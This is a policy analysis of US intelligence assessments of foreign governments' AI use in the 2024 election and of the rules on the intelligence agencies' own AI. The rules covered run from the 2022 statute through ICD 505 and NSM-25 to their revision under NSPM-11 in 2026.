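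On September 23, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) stated that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of foreign influence operations but had not so far revolutionized them. An official told reporters that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler," and that what the agencies had previously seen in other countries' elections was "now happening here" (Michigan Public, 2024).

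Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, although not all of it had been released or spread widely. Russia meant the content to help Donald Trump and damage Vice President Kamala Harris and her party. Iran used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish, which fits Haines's point about language. Pro-China accounts used AI news presenters and profile pictures to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies saw no Chinese AI operation aimed at the election's outcome.

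The analysts also said that for AI to become more dangerous, foreign operators would have to get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools undetected or build sophisticated models of their own, and then get the results to their intended audiences. In May, Haines had concentrated on the use of AI for producing content. By September her analysts were giving at least as much weight to distribution, which AI had helped with less. CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses* reported that officials also said foreign AI content was not yet good enough to fool existing detection tools.

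Russia and Iran also used older methods. Russian operators staged a video in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Iran stole material from Trump's campaign and leaked it. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) lists the leak alongside Iran's AI-written articles. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) does not mention AI. It supports Haines's judgment on China, which was staying out of the presidential race but opposing congressional candidates it saw as threats to its interests, especially over Taiwan.

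ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) forecast more foreign social media posts before the vote, some "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". The next two weeks were a fair test of the forecast and the process King had criticized. On October 25, ODNI (2024), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that Russians had made a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. On November 1, ODNI (2024) and its partners attributed to Russia another video, in which supposed Haitian immigrants claimed to be voting illegally in Georgia. On November 4, ODNI (2024) and the same agencies exposed a fake interview about election fraud in Arizona and warned that such material could incite violence against election officials.

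The agencies responded to the first two videos about a day after they appeared, well within King's 48 hours. In all three cases, state or local officials had already refuted the video before the federal agencies said who was behind it. This was close to the division of labor Haines had suggested to Rubio, and it worked better than the senators had feared. Attribution was quick, though Haines had expected AI to complicate it. The videos tested her warning about AI only indirectly, because the agencies called them "manufactured" and never said that an AI model had produced them. Last-minute fakes like the one Rubio had described did appear several times, but they may have been filmed with an actor, without AI.

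### Volume, reach and votes

Counts made outside the intelligence agencies also showed less AI use than many had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, studied all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published in December 2024, they report that half involved no intent to deceive. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or an image editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

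This is a useful check on Haines's argument about cost. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a government that wants one good fake, so AI let Russia do little that it could not already do. The saving matters far more to an operation that needs thousands of posts or articles, but few of these will appear in a database of cases that journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan's study is therefore strong evidence about conspicuous deepfakes but weak evidence about AI-written text.

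The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers see only a sample of what people post. Text is again the hardest to count, because a reader usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

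US intelligence agencies observed Russia producing large amounts of AI content, but they said much less about how many Americans saw it. They did not assess its effect on votes, because they do not analyze American public opinion or judge whether foreign operations changed a result. The Turing researchers found no evidence that AI fakes had measurably changed the elections they studied, but they lacked the data to rule out smaller effects. Haines correctly predicted that foreign governments would adopt AI, and she anticipated several of the ways they would use it. Her claim that the threat would grow as a result is harder to confirm, because nobody has shown that American voters were more deceived in 2024 than they would have been without AI.

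### The center after Haines

Haines's successor, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August 2025 that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center as part of a plan to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. She said that the center duplicated other offices' work and that the Biden administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech and censoring political opponents. Its core functions were to move elsewhere.

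Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, replied that the center existed to solve duplication by giving one office responsibility for a subject that many agencies worked on. Senator Mark Warner agreed that ODNI needed reform but said he had no confidence in Gabbard to carry it out. The argument about duplication was also weaker by August than it would have been in January, because the new administration had already disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force and closed a State Department office that worked on the same problem.

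The charge of censorship is harder to settle because outsiders can't check all of the center's notices. Most were private, and some went to companies. The center's public statements in 2024 attributed particular fakes to foreign governments and did not ask anyone to remove them. Risch's questions in May 2024 showed that some Republicans had little trust in intelligence officials on this subject well before Gabbard took over.

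The agencies' public reports have since given less attention to AI in elections. The 2025 threat assessment noted Russian deepfakes without discussing their purpose, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The March 2026 assessment gave AI far more prominence than Haines's reports had, mostly for its role in combat and in competition with China, but neither the assessment nor the Senate hearing on it included any meaningful discussion of AI in elections. Defense One reported that AI-made disinformation had nevertheless spread across social media worldwide, often with Russian or Chinese support, and that European officials were still warning about it that week.

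## The rules for AI inside the intelligence agencies

While Haines warned about foreign governments' AI, her office wrote rules for the intelligence agencies' own AI. Congress had asked for the rules in 2022. Most came out in her last nine months, and she signed the binding directive, ICD 505, three days before she left office. By then President Biden had issued a memorandum setting policy on the same subject, so the directive had to satisfy both the memorandum and a statute.

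### Congress sets a deadline

In December 2022 Congress made the DNI responsible for policies on how the agencies buy, develop, use and maintain AI, and told each agency head to name a senior official to lead the work. A year later it specified what the policies had to cover and set a deadline of December 22, 2024. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, an annotated copy of the statute (50 U.S.C. 3334m), the DNI had to set out a shared vocabulary, conditions for retraining or retiring a model, arrangements for audits, and conditions for testing whether an attacker could disable a model, corrupt it or extract private data. The DNI must also review the policies every year. The law's stated purpose was to "accelerate and increase" adoption of AI.

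John Beieler, Haines's science and technology adviser, became the intelligence community's chief AI officer in 2024. He led a council of the agencies' AI officers, who helped develop the common rules they would have to apply.

### Purchased data and foundation models

In May 2024 Haines published a framework on commercially available information, as she had promised Senator Wyden. It requires agencies to take extra precautions with the most sensitive data they buy about Americans. ICD 505 later listed the framework, which is not itself an AI policy, among the rules that agencies must follow when they train a model.

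Foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, raised the question of whether an agency that buys a model has also collected everything the model was trained on. The question matters because the training data include a great deal about Americans, and intelligence agencies may collect information about "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and some organizations) only under guidelines that the attorney general approves. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) describes a mismatch between rules designed for databases and systems that don't work like databases, and calls ODNI's interim guidance an important first step toward resolving it.

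Government lawyers wrote interim guidance for the intelligence agencies just before Biden's memorandum of October 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), from an online archive of AI policy documents, buying a model does not generally count as collecting its training data, though it might if the agency could recover the original data and had the authority and intent to do so. The rule for prompts is stricter. If a prompt returns information that the agency doesn't already hold, and someone copies, saves or uses it, the agency is presumed to have collected it, and the usual protections for Americans apply.

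This is a sensible place to draw the line, but the guidance doesn't address answers that a model invents, which an analyst could save as information about a real person. It also doesn't authorize an agency to share a model it has modified with intelligence it collected. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 strategy, under which models were supposed to belong to the whole community. The lawyers planned to review the guidance every six months.

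### NSM-25 and its limits on AI use

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. He gave ODNI these main tasks, several of them shared with other departments:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Set up a working group with the Defense Department on buying AI, which would recommend changes to purchasing rules within 210 days |
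| 45 days | Co-chair, through its chief AI officer, a new group of AI officers from the national security agencies |
| 90 days | Review intelligence priorities, so that agencies get better at spotting foreign threats to American AI and chipmaking |
| 150 days | Help the Defense Department study joint AI development with allies |
| 180 days | Identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt them |
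| 180 days | Issue guidance on AI governance and risk to all 18 elements |
| 270 days | Report to the president on progress, then every year for at least five years |

Haines left office on January 20, 2025, so most of the deadlines fell to her successors. Three days earlier, she had finished Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, the guidance for the intelligence community's 18 elements.

The limits on use are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies could not use AI to:

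- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
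- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The list of bans is less restrictive than it looks. Two cover only conduct that was already unlawful, and several others no longer apply if the agency adds testing or a warning, or has a good reason.

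Agencies could use AI for other sensitive purposes, which the framework calls "high impact", if they followed minimum safeguards. High-impact uses include identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malware that rewrites its own code without human oversight. They also include relying solely on AI to produce finished intelligence, for which agencies also had to warn readers.

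Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to compare its benefits and risks, check the quality of its data and test it in realistic conditions. Where feasible, someone outside the development team had to evaluate it. Operators needed training on how the system might fail and how to avoid trusting it too readily. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

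An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer first had to consult privacy officials or other relevant staff and find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The department head and the national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days. The DNI was to publish the number of waivers at the intelligence agencies each year. Waivers applied only to the safeguards and could not permit a prohibited use.

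### What ICD 505 requires

Haines signed ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, on January 17, 2025, which was 26 days after Congress's deadline. The original 13-page text turns much of the White House framework into orders to the agencies and formalizes the roles of the chief AI officer and the council.

Each agency must name its own chief AI officer, enter its models in a common registry, assess their likely effects and audit them periodically. Agencies keep testing models after they enter service, to catch unexpected changes in performance. An agency that expects a change to its AI to seriously disrupt another agency's work must give at least 30 days' notice. Each agency must also report every waiver within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes the waivers available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer.

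Other provisions concern the people who use AI. Anyone who receives intelligence data that AI produced or substantially influenced should be told so, perhaps through a watermark, unless secrecy prevents it. Staff must be able to challenge and reject what a model recommends, and they remain responsible for their conclusions.

Agencies can test a product they are thinking of buying without applying the directive, provided they don't use it in operations. Free public tools are exempt from most of the rules if an agency uses them unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, although the risk management rules still apply.

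ICD 505 covers only part of Congress's list. It defines AI but doesn't set out a wider vocabulary, and it lets each agency decide how often to test a model. Haines left several of the hardest questions to later guidance from the chief AI officer, including how agencies may train models on data about Americans and how to tell whether a model could leak secrets. The directive did create the offices and procedures for making these decisions.

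### An example: a model trained on secrets

An agency might buy a commercial language model, install it on government computers and train it further on its own Secret and Top Secret reports so that it can summarize new material for analysts. None of the exemptions applies once the model is in use, because the agency has modified it and controls how it runs.

Under the interim guidance, buying an AI model does not generally count as collecting its original training data. If an agency then trains the model on reports that contain information about Americans, the attorney general's guidelines govern that use. If some of that information came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the agency should first coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI. The agency then registers the model, assesses its effects, approves it for this use, and plans for tests and audits.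 A tool that only summarizes reports may not count as high impact, but it does if officials start using it to decide who is a suspected terrorist. The agency must then apply the minimum safeguards or waive them.

Next the agency's chief AI officer must decide whether the model has a "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" the classified data. The answer determines how staff mark its output:

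- **If it could reveal the data,** everything it produces is Top Secret by default and carries the most restrictive handling rules of any report it has seen. This applies even to a summary of a newspaper article, though staff may choose a different marking where existing classification guidance supports it. The model must also run on a system approved for Top Secret data.
- **If it could not,** staff classify each output as they would if a person had written it. A summary of a Secret report would normally be Secret, and a summary of a newspaper article could be unclassified.

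The rule is rightly cautious, because language models can memorize parts of their training data and repeat them in response to certain prompts. That makes the second answer hard to defend for a model trained directly on classified reports. The first answer is safe but restrictive, because colleagues with only a Secret clearance can't read even harmless output without a further review. An agency could avoid some of these restrictions by training a separate copy of the model for each classification level, at greater expense.

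When an analyst uses the model's summary in a report, readers should be told that AI was used, and the analyst is responsible for the content. If another agency finds the model in the registry and wants a copy, the agencies would need separate approval because the interim guidance doesn't authorize the transfer.

### Haines's case for working with companies

The example begins with a commercial product because private companies were building the most capable models. Haines made this a theme of a speech to intelligence contractors in Maryland on August 27, 2024. She said that when she was a physics student, the federal government paid for almost all cutting-edge work. Since then, business spending on research had accelerated while federal spending had largely leveled off. As a result, she said, companies and the universities they fund were "more often than not" at the edge of innovation in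 the fields that mattered to her.

Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines' As-Delivered Remarks at 2024 INSA/AFCEA Intelligence and National Security Summit*, gave two further reasons for closer ties. She said that company decisions now directly affected national security, and named generative AI among the technologies in which American firms gave the country an advantage. She also said that foreign spies were after those firms' secrets, which the government could help protect.

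Few of her measures were specific to AI, and some were already in place. ODNI had opened an Office of Partnership Engagement and issued guidance on a flexible type of contract that Congress had recently expanded. Agency leaders had agreed to count work with companies and universities in staff evaluations. Other measures were plans or requests for money: a team trained to lower the classification of documents so that companies could read them, an outside research council for analysts, more secure rooms for contractors, and a pilot team to share threat information with targeted industries. Haines admitted that the agencies had "often tried, and failed" to do this well, and asked her audience for patience.

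On November 22, 2024, Haines opened a National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia. In *DNI Haines Remarks at National Security Data and Policy Institute Inauguration Ceremony*, Haines (2024) argued that giving policymakers useful insight "starts with data". She wanted the institute to help with data governance and security, and to advise on preparing staff to work with machines. This work was probably as important as buying new models. The 2019 strategy had also listed usable data among its immediate tasks, and the agencies were still working on it five years later.

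### What agencies actually did with AI

The best public example of AI use from Haines's term is Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA developed. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using it to summarize open-source material and ask follow-up questions. Such wide use doesn't show that the tool improved their analysis. Little or no public evidence shows how many models the agencies have registered, how their audits turned out, how many waivers they granted, or whether AI changed an important judgment. Publishing the number of waivers each year would have filled a small part of this gap.

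More recent reports mainly describe reorganizations. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that the NSA would begin setting up an AI mission center in October 2026. The CIA had created an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which had already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The office fits Haines's argument about companies quite well, although a different administration set it up.

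### Too many exceptions, or too many rules?

The American Civil Liberties Union responded to NSM-25 in October 2024 by arguing that national security agencies should not be left to police themselves. Each agency's chief AI officer is supposed to promote AI and remove barriers to its use, but also oversees compliance and can waive the safeguards. The White House framework creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and people harmed by a secret system may never find out about it.

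Defenders of the policy can answer that waivers are temporary, need written reasons and cannot lift a ban. Privacy officers must also include them in reports that go to Congress. Breaking Defense (2024) fairly described the aim as regulating sensitive uses without slowing the technology race with China. The waiver requirements would make it hard for an agency to hide a waiver from its superiors, but the critics are right that they don't provide an independent judge of whether the waiver was justified.

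Advocates of faster adoption, by contrast, complain that the rules were too restrictive. In June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". John Ratcliffe, who preceded Haines as DNI and now runs the CIA, said that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

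ICD 505 requires registration and audits well beyond high-impact uses, so the paperwork could slow down a small, harmless tool. But Haines's rules allowed some risk. They let agencies try products before buying them and waive safeguards that got in the way of critical work. Haines had also argued in 2020 that testing speeds up adoption. NSPM-11 keeps requirements for testing, reliability and human accountability, and it gives no example of a project that Haines's rules delayed. The rules may have slowed adoption, but there is little public evidence that they did.

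### The rules after Haines

The Trump administration's first change to ICD 505 was small. Under the original directive, the intelligence community's diversity chief helped ensure that AI complied with discrimination and accessibility laws, and advised on unintended bias. The amended version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites three of Trump's orders of January 20, 2025, and removes that role. It keeps the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the duties to look for unintended bias, but no longer mentions accessibility.

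The amendment kept the references to NSM-25 and its framework. It also kept a reference to chief AI officers appointed under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although Trump had revoked that order in one of the orders the amendment cites. The amendment looks like a quick removal of the diversity office rather than a review of AI policy.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" when he signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. That guidance almost certainly includes the companion framework and its list of prohibited uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the new memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service.

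ICD 505 probably remains in force, though its status is less clear. NSPM-11 doesn't name it, and ODNI appears to have issued no public notice withdrawing it. The Federation of American Scientists lists the directive without marking it as rescinded, though the list may be out of date. ICD 505 could count as "associated guidance", because Haines wrote it partly to carry out NSM-25. But it also rests on the statute, and NSPM-11 separately orders agency heads to update their existing policies, which suggests that those policies stay in place until someone changes them. Even if the directive is still in force, its requirements to follow use restrictions and conduct impact assessments depend on two documents that the president has withdrawn.

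The trade publication FCW reported in March 2026 that ODNI was working on a new AI framework, which may replace the existing rules. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026) mentions it in one sentence, about developing policy and standards to speed up the use of AI in cybersecurity and other technology. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) adds little detail, and ODNI has apparently not published a finished version.

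The DNI must still have an AI policy and review it every year, because Congress has kept the statute that requires this. In December 2025 Congress extended the statute to require standards for testing AI models in proportion to their risk, and wrote the title of chief AI officer into law for each agency. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, by then the DNI, also took charge of AI policy at the White House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Holding both roles gives him unusual influence over the rules that come next.
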